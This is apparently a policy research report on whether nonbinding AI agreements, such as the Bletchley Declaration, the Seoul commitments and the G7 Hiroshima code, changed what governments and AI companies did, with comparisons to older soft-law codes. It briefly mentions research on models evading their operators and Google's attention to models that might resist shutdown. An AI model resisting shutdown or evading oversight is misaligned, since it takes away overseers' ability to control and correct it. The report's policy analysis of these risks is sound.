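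Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), took the British institute's partnership with military scientists as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. Kyle said the British institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

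Hogarth's description fits the work on testing AI models for weapons and hacking risks, but not the founding paper's extensive plans to study bias, privacy and effects on democracy. Carvao is right that the American government changed its priorities, most obviously on foreign regulation. But MacKenzie also has a point, because CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept testing models under voluntary agreements with companies. It also outlasted the executive order that its predecessor was created to support.

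### What continued after the renaming

The British institute's later work was broader than its new name suggests. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*, the institute reported in December 2025 that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. It had also studied how persuasive chatbots are and how many people use them for emotional purposes. The 2023 list of societal impacts had included manipulation and psychological effects, so the government seems to have dropped bias but not the whole area. The institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", without mentioning security or catastrophe.

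Work on loss of control also continued, although the press release had not mentioned it. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government should not ignore this. In July 2025 the British and Canadian institutes announced the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control and in line with human values. The Japanese Cabinet Office puts the fund at about 3 billion yen.

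Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley and which California's legislators also used. He could have quoted the Declaration, which Britain had written as the summit's host and which raised the same problem of control, but a scientific assessment is probably more useful than a diplomatic phrase to a minister defending a budget. The summit thus had some influence on how Britain justified this part of the mandate, but through the research it commissioned rather than the Declaration's wording.

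CAISI's 2025 mandate directs the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and its examples don't include loss of control. CAISI can still study the subject, particularly if tests begin to show models evading their operators, but the word "demonstrable" gives officials a reason to rank it below weapons and hacking. Britain and the United States had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about control, but by mid-2025 only the British government was citing the problem as a reason for its institute's work.

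## Did these texts change what AI companies promised and did?

In the first ten days of February 2025, six AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, policies that explain which model capabilities a developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. All six had promised at the Seoul summit to do so by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February. This is the most visible response by companies on record to a nonbinding international AI text. The G7's Hiroshima code describes dangers in much more detail than the Seoul commitments do, and companies have written dozens of reports under it, but there is little sign that it led them to adopt new practices.

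### Reporting under the Hiroshima code

The G7 released the code in October 2023 without a list of company signatories. Inflection AI, an American start-up, endorsed all eleven of the code's actions the same day in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. It said the code "builds on existing commitments", such as those the company had made to the White House in July. It did not name anything it would now do differently.

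An endorsement of this kind gives outsiders nothing to check, so in March 2024 G7 ministers called for a way to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD designed one. CAIDP, a group that campaigns for binding AI rules, reports in its timeline *Hiroshima AI Process* that 20 organisations from ten countries tested it that summer. On 7 February 2025, the OECD opened the reporting framework to all eligible organisations.

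The framework is a questionnaire with 39 questions. The first-round version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, begins with a question about how an organisation classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Others concern testing, security, privacy, watermarks, research and support for the UN's development goals. The questionnaire leaves out the code's strongest language about risk. None of the questions mentions chemical or biological weapons, models that copy themselves, or a chain reaction across a city, although the G7 had listed all of these for developers to test for. A company could therefore answer every question without revealing whether it tested for any of them. The questions on security are much more specific. For example, the OECD asked how companies limit access to model weights and whether they have a programme to detect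 insider threats.

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 from 2026. Sixteen of the first 25 organisations reported again, apparently including Google, so 44 separate organisations have reported. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as several Japanese telecoms companies, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Meta, Mistral and xAI have not reported, though Meta and Mistral helped design the questionnaire, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Chinese developers were not eligible in the first round, which was open only to organisations from countries with certain ties to the OECD.

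No French organisation reported in the first round, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency. Recruitment by the French government may explain the increase, although the OECD also revised the framework that year to attract a wider range of organisations, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Only two Canadian organisations, both from the TELUS group, reported in 2025, when Canada held the presidency. The code's wording cannot explain the French increase, because it was the same in both years.

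The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises its 2025 analysis of the first 20 reports. Organisations identified risks in very different ways. Larger technology firms concentrated more on systemic risks, and developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. A few organisations were looking at security problems related to artificial general intelligence. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted watermarks or similar tools. The findings describe what companies were doing in 2025, but not when or why they started.

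For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues read 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and most answers were too general to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test results, and most did not clearly separate measures in place from those they were planning or trying out. This was partly because many questions on the form ask whether an organisation does something, so a company can answer truthfully and still reveal very little.

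Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies explain how their governance has changed over time, whether because of the framework or for other reasons. The OECD did not ask for this in its first-round questionnaire, so companies have had little occasion to credit the code with a new practice. Their silence is weaker evidence that the code had no effect than it would be if the OECD had asked.

### What companies credit to the code

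The reports of two leading developers rely heavily on policies the companies had written for themselves. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), most answers refer the reader to the company's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. The company does not credit any practice to the code. On the hub, Anthropic lists the code and the Seoul commitments as "related commitments" beside its Responsible Scaling Policy. But it published that policy in September 2023, a month before the code and eight months before Seoul, so neither text can be the reason the policy exists.

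OpenAI gave fuller answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Its answers on identifying and testing for risks rely mainly on its Preparedness Framework. They also cite American and international technical standards and OpenAI's testing agreements with the British and American safety institutes. The Preparedness Framework came out in December 2023, seven weeks after the code, so the code could have influenced it, but OpenAI does not claim this in those answers.

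The best evidence that the code had an effect comes from interviews in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) with staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Most of the interviewees had written their organisation's answers. Some said they had mainly rearranged information that was already public. Others had to gather new information and write new documents, and several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate the departments involved. Many interviewees still found this coordination useful, because it made legal, technical and management staff agree on who was responsible for what.

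In a shorter account, the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the same researchers write that the framework leads companies to disclose "in ways they might not have previously considered". This is probably true of some smaller organisations, but the effect comes from filling in a questionnaire, and one based on a code with milder risk language would presumably have had the same effect. The interviewees also had some reason to describe their own work as worthwhile, and the researchers could not interview eight organisations, including Anthropic.

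Companies were much less keen on being compared. When Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo, some participants objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple rankings might drive companies away. This is a general problem with voluntary reporting, because an outside score would put more pressure on weak performers, who are free to leave.

### The Seoul deadline

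Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each signatory company was to publish a safety framework by the summit in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would count as intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company decided for itself which risks were severe and when they became intolerable.

Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve signatories with published frameworks in March 2025.

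| First published framework | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024) | None |
| Between the summit and the February 2025 deadline | Naver (2024); Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (February 2025, xAI's as a draft) | Magic (2024) |
| By March 2025 | None | Nvidia |
| Not on METR's list in March 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

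Of the original sixteen companies, three already had a framework, seven produced one by the deadline and six missed it. The deadline probably explains the timing, since several of these companies had been working on frontier models for years, yet six of them published within about a week of one another. Microsoft and Amazon presented their documents as fulfilling their Seoul commitments. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and did not release a final version until August 2025.

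This comparison is the best available test of whether an international text affected companies, but companies had other reasons to write a framework in 2024. The EU had adopted the AI Act, drafts of its Code of Practice already asked developers for something similar, and California's SB 1047 had come close to becoming law. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also belonged to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already had frameworks to share. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft might well have published frameworks during 2025 even without the Seoul commitments. These other pressures explain less about Naver, from South Korea, which hosted the summit, or G42, from the United Arab Emirates.

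The summits may also have influenced some of the frameworks that count as "before Seoul", in which case the comparison would understate the summits' effect. Google published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, when companies must already have known roughly what they were going to sign. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before Bletchley.

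There is no good control group either. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign and had published no comparable framework by the deadline. But three other Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, did sign and are also missing from METR's list, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers. Inflection AI endorsed the Hiroshima code and signed in Seoul, but it did not report to the OECD and is not on METR's list. By the time of the summit, however, most of its staff had left for Microsoft, and it was no longer trying to build the most advanced models.

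Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. Cohere's framework counts as published, even though it dealt mostly with risks to its business customers and less with the large-scale harms that concerned governments.

The description of risk in the Seoul text probably had little effect on the new frameworks, even if the deadline prompted most of them. Companies came up with the idea of thresholds that trigger safeguards, and the Seoul signatories extended a practice that Anthropic and OpenAI had already adopted. If they had written "serious" instead of "severe", or "unacceptable" instead of "intolerable", Microsoft and Meta would very likely have published the same documents in the same week. The wording that mattered was about what to publish and when. Without the deadline, some companies might have taken much longer.

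### Later revisions and compulsory publication

Companies have since loosened some parts of their frameworks and tightened others. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main risk categories. It also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. In September 2025 Google added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks and gave more attention to models that might resist being shut down. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and gave up its promise to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It replaced that promise with published safety goals and regular reports on risk.

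Anthropic's change is difficult to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model when the risk is intolerable, but it is also hard to call a breach. Each company sets its own thresholds and may revise them, and the signatories created no body to judge whether a revision is consistent with the original promise. To close this gap, the signatories would have needed to agree on common thresholds, or at least on who could approve a change. A more alarming description of the risk would not have been enough.

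Legislators have since made some of this compulsory, through the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 from January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. A large developer that publishes its first framework now may be doing so because the law requires it, so the Seoul comparison is useful only for the period up to about the end of 2025.

Under the California law, a developer can still loosen its published framework, but it may be penalized for breaking a promise that remains in the text. The Seoul commitments carried no such penalty.

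### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

The most detailed check of AI companies' promises concerns a national text, the White House commitments of 2023, from which the G7 took much of its language. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, the eight that followed in September and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company received one point for an indicator if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it was keeping the promise, and otherwise none.

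The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of three points, and only Anthropic had disclosed a programme to detect insider threats. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to disclose it. Some signatories also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. The score therefore measures disclosure better than it measures security. Still, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn the point for each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without helping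 attackers.

Other results depended heavily on how the commitments were worded. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but many earned their points automatically because they did not make audio or image models. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would want to do anyway for advertising. Because the White House had listed specific risks to test for, the researchers could establish that only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for testing against all of them.

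Other promises were vaguer. Companies had promised "generally" to advance privacy, protect children and empower their trust and safety teams, so Wang and colleagues had to invent a minimum standard for each. They gave credit for constructive steps even where a company also did things that worked against the promise. Meta, for instance, earned the point on children for its work with child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. They named ambiguous wording as a main source of their initial disagreements. If researchers with a written scoring guide disagree on about a quarter of the scores, a government official or a journalist will find it even harder to say that a company has broken a promise.

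Vagueness also affected which models the promises covered. The July text applied to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company some way behind the leaders might never have released a model that qualified. For the September group, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one, which covered far more of the signatories' future products. This wider scope had nothing to do with how strongly the text described the danger.

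The scores do not show that the commitments changed what companies did. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the text better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, who averaged 74% against 41% for the other ten companies, may likewise have already been more careful. Because a company can score well by promising what it already does, the researchers would have needed scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that did not sign, to find out whether the commitments made a difference. They recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment six months after making it, partly so that outsiders can tell what has changed.

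### How many companies cite the EU AI Act?

Companies appear to pay more attention to a binding law than to the voluntary texts, though the available figures do not allow a proper comparison. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that the Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed what 2,973 companies worldwide disclosed about their use of AI. Of those that cited the EU AI Act, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. American companies made up 35% of this non-EU group, and information technology firms nearly 40%.

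Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of these referred to the Act. This implies that about 200 companies, or 7% of the total, cited it, and that fewer than 100 of those were based outside the EU. *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a wider report from the AI Company Data Initiative, which collected the data, found that many companies were experimenting with AI faster than they were setting up oversight.

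Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies that cite the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but where a company is based does not settle this. As Hajdari also explains, the Act applies to foreign companies whose AI systems people use in the EU. Many of the American and Asian firms in the count probably sell there and cite the Act because it binds them. For these companies, the figure reflects the Act's legal reach and the size of the European market, and is not evidence that they find the EU's description of risk persuasive.

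Companies can also cite the Act without complying with it. Those that cited it were more likely to have an AI strategy and board oversight. But even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI might harm employees' rights.

No one appears to have published a similar count for the OECD Principles or the Hiroshima code. The nearest figure is the 44 organisations that have voluntarily filled in the OECD's reporting form on the code, whereas the Foundation searched companies' general disclosures for references to the Act. A fair comparison would search the same 2,973 companies' documents for all three texts and separate the firms that the Act binds from the rest.

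Companies' reports to the OECD were about the G7's Hiroshima code, but they hint that other texts also influenced what companies did. The OECD found that companies' approaches to classifying risk followed frameworks such as its own Principles and the EU AI Act. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also noticed the emphasis on EU legislation. xAI has never reported under the Hiroshima code, but it has aligned itself with parts of the EU's Code of Practice, as have Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The Foundation attributes this to their interest in keeping access to the European market.

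## How does the AI record compare with nonbinding agreements in other fields?

Governments wrote nonbinding codes long before AI, and parts of some are now law in dozens of countries. Four are useful for comparison: the World Health Organization (WHO) code on marketing baby formula, the OECD's privacy guidelines, the UN principles on business and human rights, and the international recommendations against money laundering. Their wording reached national law, and in some places it affected what the law required. But in each case, groups such as campaigners, officials with a draft bill, or banks wary of blacklisted countries also pushed for its adoption. The AI texts have had much less of this support, though most are only two or three years old.

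### Why governments copy one another

*Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), the opening article of a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, describes four mechanisms of policy diffusion: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Its null hypothesis is that each government decides independently, based on its own circumstances. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett wanted to explain why whole policies such as privatisation spread. They did not ask whether the exact words of an international text matter, but each mechanism suggests an answer.

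Coercion means that a powerful country or institution pressures a weaker one into adopting a policy, such as by attaching conditions to a loan. To demonstrate it, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure and how, and show that they wanted this particular policy. A text's wording should matter in these cases only if the powerful party checks compliance against it. For example, a government that needs money from the International Monetary Fund will read the loan conditions closely, but it can ignore a communiqué that the Fund never mentions.

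Governments that compete for investment and export markets copy their rivals' policies. In the same symposium, Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found that developing countries were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors once their main competitors had done so. Investors care about costs and legal rights, so how a text describes danger should make little difference unless it changes one of these.

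Governments learn when new evidence changes their beliefs about what works. A description of danger could matter if it told officials something they didn't know, from a source they trusted. But governments can learn selectively. Lee and Strang found that wealthy countries took notice when cuts in public employment seemed to help other economies, but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. California's legislators were similarly selective, on a small scale, when they took a list of AI dangers from an expert report and left out the word "unclear".

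Emulation means adopting what respected governments or experts consider appropriate, often without knowing whether it works. Wording should matter most in emulation, because using the accepted vocabulary is an easy way for a country to show that it belongs, though the country may adopt nothing more. Strang and Chang found that many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. If emulation is at work, official language should spread much further than changes in practice.

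### Easy promises

Governments often prefer nonbinding texts for reasons that also apply to AI. They can agree on such a text faster and give up less sovereignty, and countries with different aims can compromise more easily. A nonbinding text also suits a subject that nobody understands well yet, because governments can change course without breaking a treaty.

An agreement can be soft in three ways: it may create no legal obligation, use vague terms, or give no outside body the job of interpreting and monitoring it. An agreement can be soft in one way but not another. For example, WHO's code on marketing infant formula creates no legal duty, but it is precise enough for officials to score a national law against it. The Bletchley Declaration is soft in all three ways.

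High compliance with a nonbinding text may only mean that the text called for little. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, made this argument about treaties, in reply to scholars who had found that states usually comply even without much enforcement. In the paper's example, a school board member counts wrong notes at concerts to judge whether rehearsals are useful. An orchestra whose district has cut rehearsals by 75% may make no more mistakes than one whose district has cut nothing, because it may have chosen easier music. Governments likewise choose which agreements to make, and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

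Downs and colleagues therefore look at an agreement's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate the problem with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A threat to suspend the agreement for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even a threat to end it forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%. A nonbinding text usually carries no such threat, so by this reasoning it would either ask for little or be largely ignored.

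Ten of the sixteen original signatories to the Seoul company commitments had published an AI safety framework by the deadline, but three of the ten already had one before the summit, so the promise to publish required nothing new of those three.

The argument applies less well where everyone benefits from following the same rule and nobody gains by cheating. Agreeing on a definition is closer to this situation, and several legislatures have adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system. Its wide use shows that the OECD has influence, but is little evidence of whether governments would follow a text with burdensome provisions.

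### The baby formula code

WHO's member states adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes on 21 May 1981. The vote was 118 to one, with the United States against and Argentina, Japan and South Korea abstaining, according to a note to WHO's *Assembly Resolution on a Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes* (1981). The code restricts how companies promote formula to the public, in hospitals and through health workers. *Globalization, first-foods systems transformations and corporate power* recounts how the industry and friendly governments lobbied to weaken the code's legal status, scope and wording while WHO and UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, were drafting it. The companies evidently thought the code's wording could cost them money even though it was nonbinding.

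By 2011, 103 countries had some form of law based on the code, and by 2016, 135 did, according to Down To Earth, an Indian magazine. WHO and UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024) puts the number at 146 of 194 countries in March 2024. Some of the increase comes from better records. Singapore, for instance, left the group with no legal measures because researchers noticed food regulations it had amended in 2019.

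Most countries have adopted only part of the code. WHO, UNICEF and the International Baby Food Action Network, a campaign network, score each country's law out of 100, giving points for each provision it contains. In 2024, 33 countries scored 75 or more, 40 scored between 50 and 75, and 73 scored below 50. The other 48 had no legal measures at all. The top group had grown from 25 countries in April 2020, according to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Policies Relating to Breastfeeding Promotion, Protection, and Support*.

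Governments tended to leave out the provisions that interfere with relations between companies and doctors. Laws in 115 countries cover promotional devices in shops and laws in 89 cover advertising, but only 34 countries fully prohibit gifts to health workers, and only 22 prohibit companies from sponsoring health workers' professional meetings. Of the 73 countries with low scores, 46 are in WHO's European region. An EU directive gave only some of the code's provisions legal force across the bloc, and few governments there have gone much further.

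Governments had a good deal of help turning the code into law. UNICEF's office for West and Central Africa published an annotated model law in 2022, and its South Asian office has one that also covers digital marketing. In June 2023, delegates from about 130 countries went to Geneva for advice on legislation and enforcement. Campaigners could also point to binding law, because UN human rights bodies treat adopting the code as part of governments' obligations under the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

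Domestic politics mattered as well. It still took organised advocacy to get the code into law more than three decades after the vote in Geneva. Kenya passed its law in 2012, 31 years after the code, and *Generating political priority for breastfeeding and the adoption of Kenya's 2012 BMS* emphasises the role of women leaders. Michaud-Létourneau, Gayard and Pelletier (2019), in *Translating the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes into national measures*, examined nine countries, including seven in Southeast Asia where they followed events for 22 months. UNICEF and Alive & Thrive, a breastfeeding initiative, were lobbying for national measures at the time.

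Enforcement is much weaker than adoption. Among countries with legal measures, 64% define penalties, but only 18% specify how officials should decide on and impose them. *Breastfeeding Promotion, Support and Protection*, a review of six national programmes, found that all the countries with laws struggled to enforce them. Even so, the rules reduced the influence of formula companies, particularly in Bangladesh and Sri Lanka. In the Philippines, which had passed a law in 1986, exclusive breastfeeding still fell when official promotion waned and companies increased their marketing.

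WHO and UNICEF report that 53% of infants under six months are exclusively breastfed in countries whose laws contain at least three provisions on monitoring and enforcement, compared with 27% where the laws contain none. This comparison cannot establish that the laws caused the difference, because the strongest laws are concentrated in Africa, the Eastern Mediterranean and South-East Asia, where income, work and custom also affect how mothers feed their babies. WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), the next edition of the report, also finds an association between stronger laws and breastfeeding. Governments can also repeal such measures. Ukraine recently repealed some that were based on the code, which slightly lowered its score.

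### Privacy and human rights

The OECD adopted its privacy guidelines in September 1980. They contain eight basic principles, such as collecting only the data one needs and using it only for the stated purpose. Sweden, West Germany and France had already passed data protection laws in the 1970s, so the guidelines partly recorded what some members were doing. They had a clearer effect in Australia and New Zealand, whose Privacy Acts of 1988 and 1993 both refer to them in their opening passages.

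Michael Kirby, an Australian judge, chaired the OECD group that drafted the privacy guidelines while also heading Australia's law reform commission, which recommended a privacy law in 1983. The guidelines supplied much of the content of the Act that Parliament passed in 1988. Parliament acted only after a public fight over a proposed national identity card had made privacy a political issue, which helps explain the timing.

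Binding European law later did more than the OECD guidelines to spread data protection around the world. The Council of Europe opened a data protection treaty for signature in January 1981, only four months after the OECD guidelines and with similar principles. In 1995 the EU restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, which gave foreign governments a commercial reason to legislate. Well over 100 countries now have data protection laws, not all of which can be credited to the OECD. The United States, an OECD member that supported the guidelines, still had no general federal privacy law for businesses 45 years later.

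The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights were written after UN member states declined, in 2004, to adopt stronger draft norms that would have placed human rights duties directly on companies. The UN then appointed John Ruggie, a political scientist, to recommend what to do instead. He proposed 31 principles, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in June 2011. Under these principles, companies should carry out "human rights due diligence", which means finding out where their business harms people, acting to prevent that harm and reporting what they have done. Company lawyers already used "due diligence" for the checks they make before an acquisition.

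In this case a particular phrase does seem to have helped, because it gave campaigners and legislators a procedure that they could turn into a legal duty. France did this in March 2017 with a law that requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious abuses, including by their suppliers. French campaigners had worked for such a law for years, and they gained support after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. The disaster drew more attention from politicians than anything in the UN text did.

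Before the law took effect, France's Constitutional Council struck out its fines, though victims could still sue. In 2024, the EU adopted its own due diligence directive, which cited the UN principles and covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to raise these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, drop the EU-wide rules on civil liability and delay the duties until 2029. The UN principles had not changed, but companies had complained about costs and European governments had become more worried about competitiveness.

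### Money laundering and the blacklist

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, issued 40 nonbinding recommendations against money laundering in 1990. In June 1991 the European Community passed a directive against money laundering, and one of its recitals refers to the FATF's recommendations by name. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to following the recommendations.

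Much of this success comes from pressure that the AI texts lack. Assessors from other countries examine each government's laws and practice, and the FATF publishes lists of those that fall short. Foreign banks treat listed countries as risky, so transactions become slower and more expensive. The FATF put 15 countries and territories on its first blacklist in June 2000. The Philippines was one of them, and it passed its first law against money laundering in September 2001. When the FATF found the law too weak and threatened further measures, Congress strengthened it in March 2003. The country came off the list in February 2005.

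FATF assessors grade countries against the text, so its descriptions of risk can also affect national policy. After the attacks of September 2001, the FATF described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to use by terrorists. Charities complained that governments were using this recommendation to justify restrictions on legitimate groups, and the FATF removed the phrase in 2016. Some of these governments may have wanted to control charities anyway, but the recommendation let ministers say that an international body required the restrictions and would check on them. A minister could not justify a policy this way by citing the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration.

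This kind of pressure is better at producing laws than at reducing crime. In 2022 the FATF found that countries had satisfactorily put 76% of its standards into their laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many used those laws poorly. A government that wants to leave the list has a stronger incentive to pass the laws assessors ask for than to prosecute its own banks.

### AI at the same age

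| Nonbinding text | An early law that used it | What helped it into law | Main shortfall or retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO formula code, 1981 | Sri Lanka, 1981 | Campaigners, model laws, scoring | Partial adoption, weak enforcement |
| OECD privacy guidelines, 1980 | Australia, 1988 | Law reformers; later, EU limits on data transfers | No general US law for businesses |
| UN Guiding Principles, 2011 | France, 2017 | Campaigners, a factory disaster | EU narrowed its directive |
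| FATF recommendations, 1990 | European Community, 1991 | Peer review, blacklists, banks | Laws stronger than practice |
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | United States, 2021 | Need for a shared definition | Principles too general to copy |
| Hiroshima code and Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | EU, 2024 | Negotiators short of time | Risk list placed in a recital |

Comparing 45 years of the formula code with three years of the Hiroshima code would be unfair. Of the six countries in the breastfeeding review, two had passed laws within three years of the formula code, a third after five and another two after 16. France took nearly six years to turn the UN principles into a duty on companies, and Australia took eight to pass its Privacy Act. By this standard, lawmakers have not been slow to use the AI texts. The OECD's definition was in American law within two years, and EU negotiators copied the G7's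 list of risks within six weeks.

However, the speed of adoption can be misleading. Kenya's legislators acted on a code that had been available for three decades, so its age does little to explain why they acted. The EU negotiators had a nearly finished bill and needed wording for it, so their quick copying shows only that the text was convenient.

The differences in support are more informative than the differences in age, because some of the older texts had support from early on. No AI text considered here has an equivalent of UNICEF's model laws, although some governments have asked the OECD for help with drafting. WHO and UNICEF score what a law contains, whereas the OECD counts any national initiative related to one of its Principles. Under the Hiroshima code, companies write their own reports and nobody grades them. The groups and legislators who pressed for AI safety laws in California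 relied on scientists and company policies far more than on any diplomatic text.

Incentives are also scarce. *Soft law 2.0*, a review from Arizona State University, found 634 nonbinding AI programmes published by the end of 2019, more than 94% of them since 2015. It argues that programmes must give organisations a reason to comply, such as access to insurance or research grants, or the hope of avoiding stricter law. Video game publishers, for example, created their own age ratings to keep governments from intervening. The White House commitments and the Hiroshima code both anticipated later regulation, so companies had some incentive to comply in the hope of avoiding stricter law. That incentive weakens if companies stop expecting new law, and ends if the law passes despite their compliance.

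Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, is more optimistic and describes soft law as a "living laboratory" where governments can test rules before making them binding. His main example is the EU AI Act. He traces its requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. He does not compare the texts or ask what the Act would have contained without the guidelines. But their influence is plausible, because the European Commission appointed the experts and then drafted the law. An international body rarely has both roles. The OECD can recommend a principle to a national ministry, but it depends on officials there to support including it in a bill.

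### Which mechanism fits AI best?

Emulation fits most of the AI findings, though governments seem to have emulated one another more than they followed texts. For example, Japan's prime minister cited the British and American safety institutes when he announced a Japanese institute that could work with them. This was probably not learning as Simmons and colleagues use the term, because the British institute was only seven weeks old and had no record of success.

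Emulation would also explain why ethical vocabulary has spread further than specific commitments in national AI strategies, and why promises are easy to drop. Britain could stop its institute's work on bias without answering to anyone, much as countries could ratify the labour treaties without raising welfare spending.

The OECD's definition of an AI system spread for a different reason. Simmons and colleagues note that powerful governments' policies can become focal points, which others adopt because everyone gains from using the same rule. They class this as a soft form of coercion, but there is little sign that anyone was pressured to adopt the OECD's definition.

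Learning best explains the influence of the International AI Safety Report, which British officials and California legislators used as evidence about the dangers of AI. Competition, or at least the wish to sell in a large market, better explains why companies cite the EU AI Act and align with its Code of Practice. Coercion is almost absent, because no international body can blacklist a country for ignoring the Hiroshima code.

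None of the four mechanisms explains California's definition of catastrophic risk very well, because its thresholds came out of bargaining within the state. It is hard to rule out that California decided independently. New York's copying of California's law is a clear case of diffusion, but between two American states.

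## Does stronger language in a nonbinding text lead to more compliance?

G20 governments keep their summit promises somewhat more often when they word them firmly, according to the G7 and G20 Research Groups, a network of scholars and students centred on the University of Toronto. The groups have tracked G7 promises since 1996 and G20 promises since 2008, and their scores are the most direct quantitative evidence on wording in nonbinding texts. But the pattern is weak, and governments may save firm wording for promises they already mean to keep.

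A government can make the language of a nonbinding text stronger by using a firm verb ("we will" rather than "we support"), accepting a precise duty with a date or a sum of money, or describing a danger in alarming terms. The Toronto data cover the first two. The word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration describes a danger, so the data bear only indirectly on the negotiators' decision to include it.

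### How researchers score a promise

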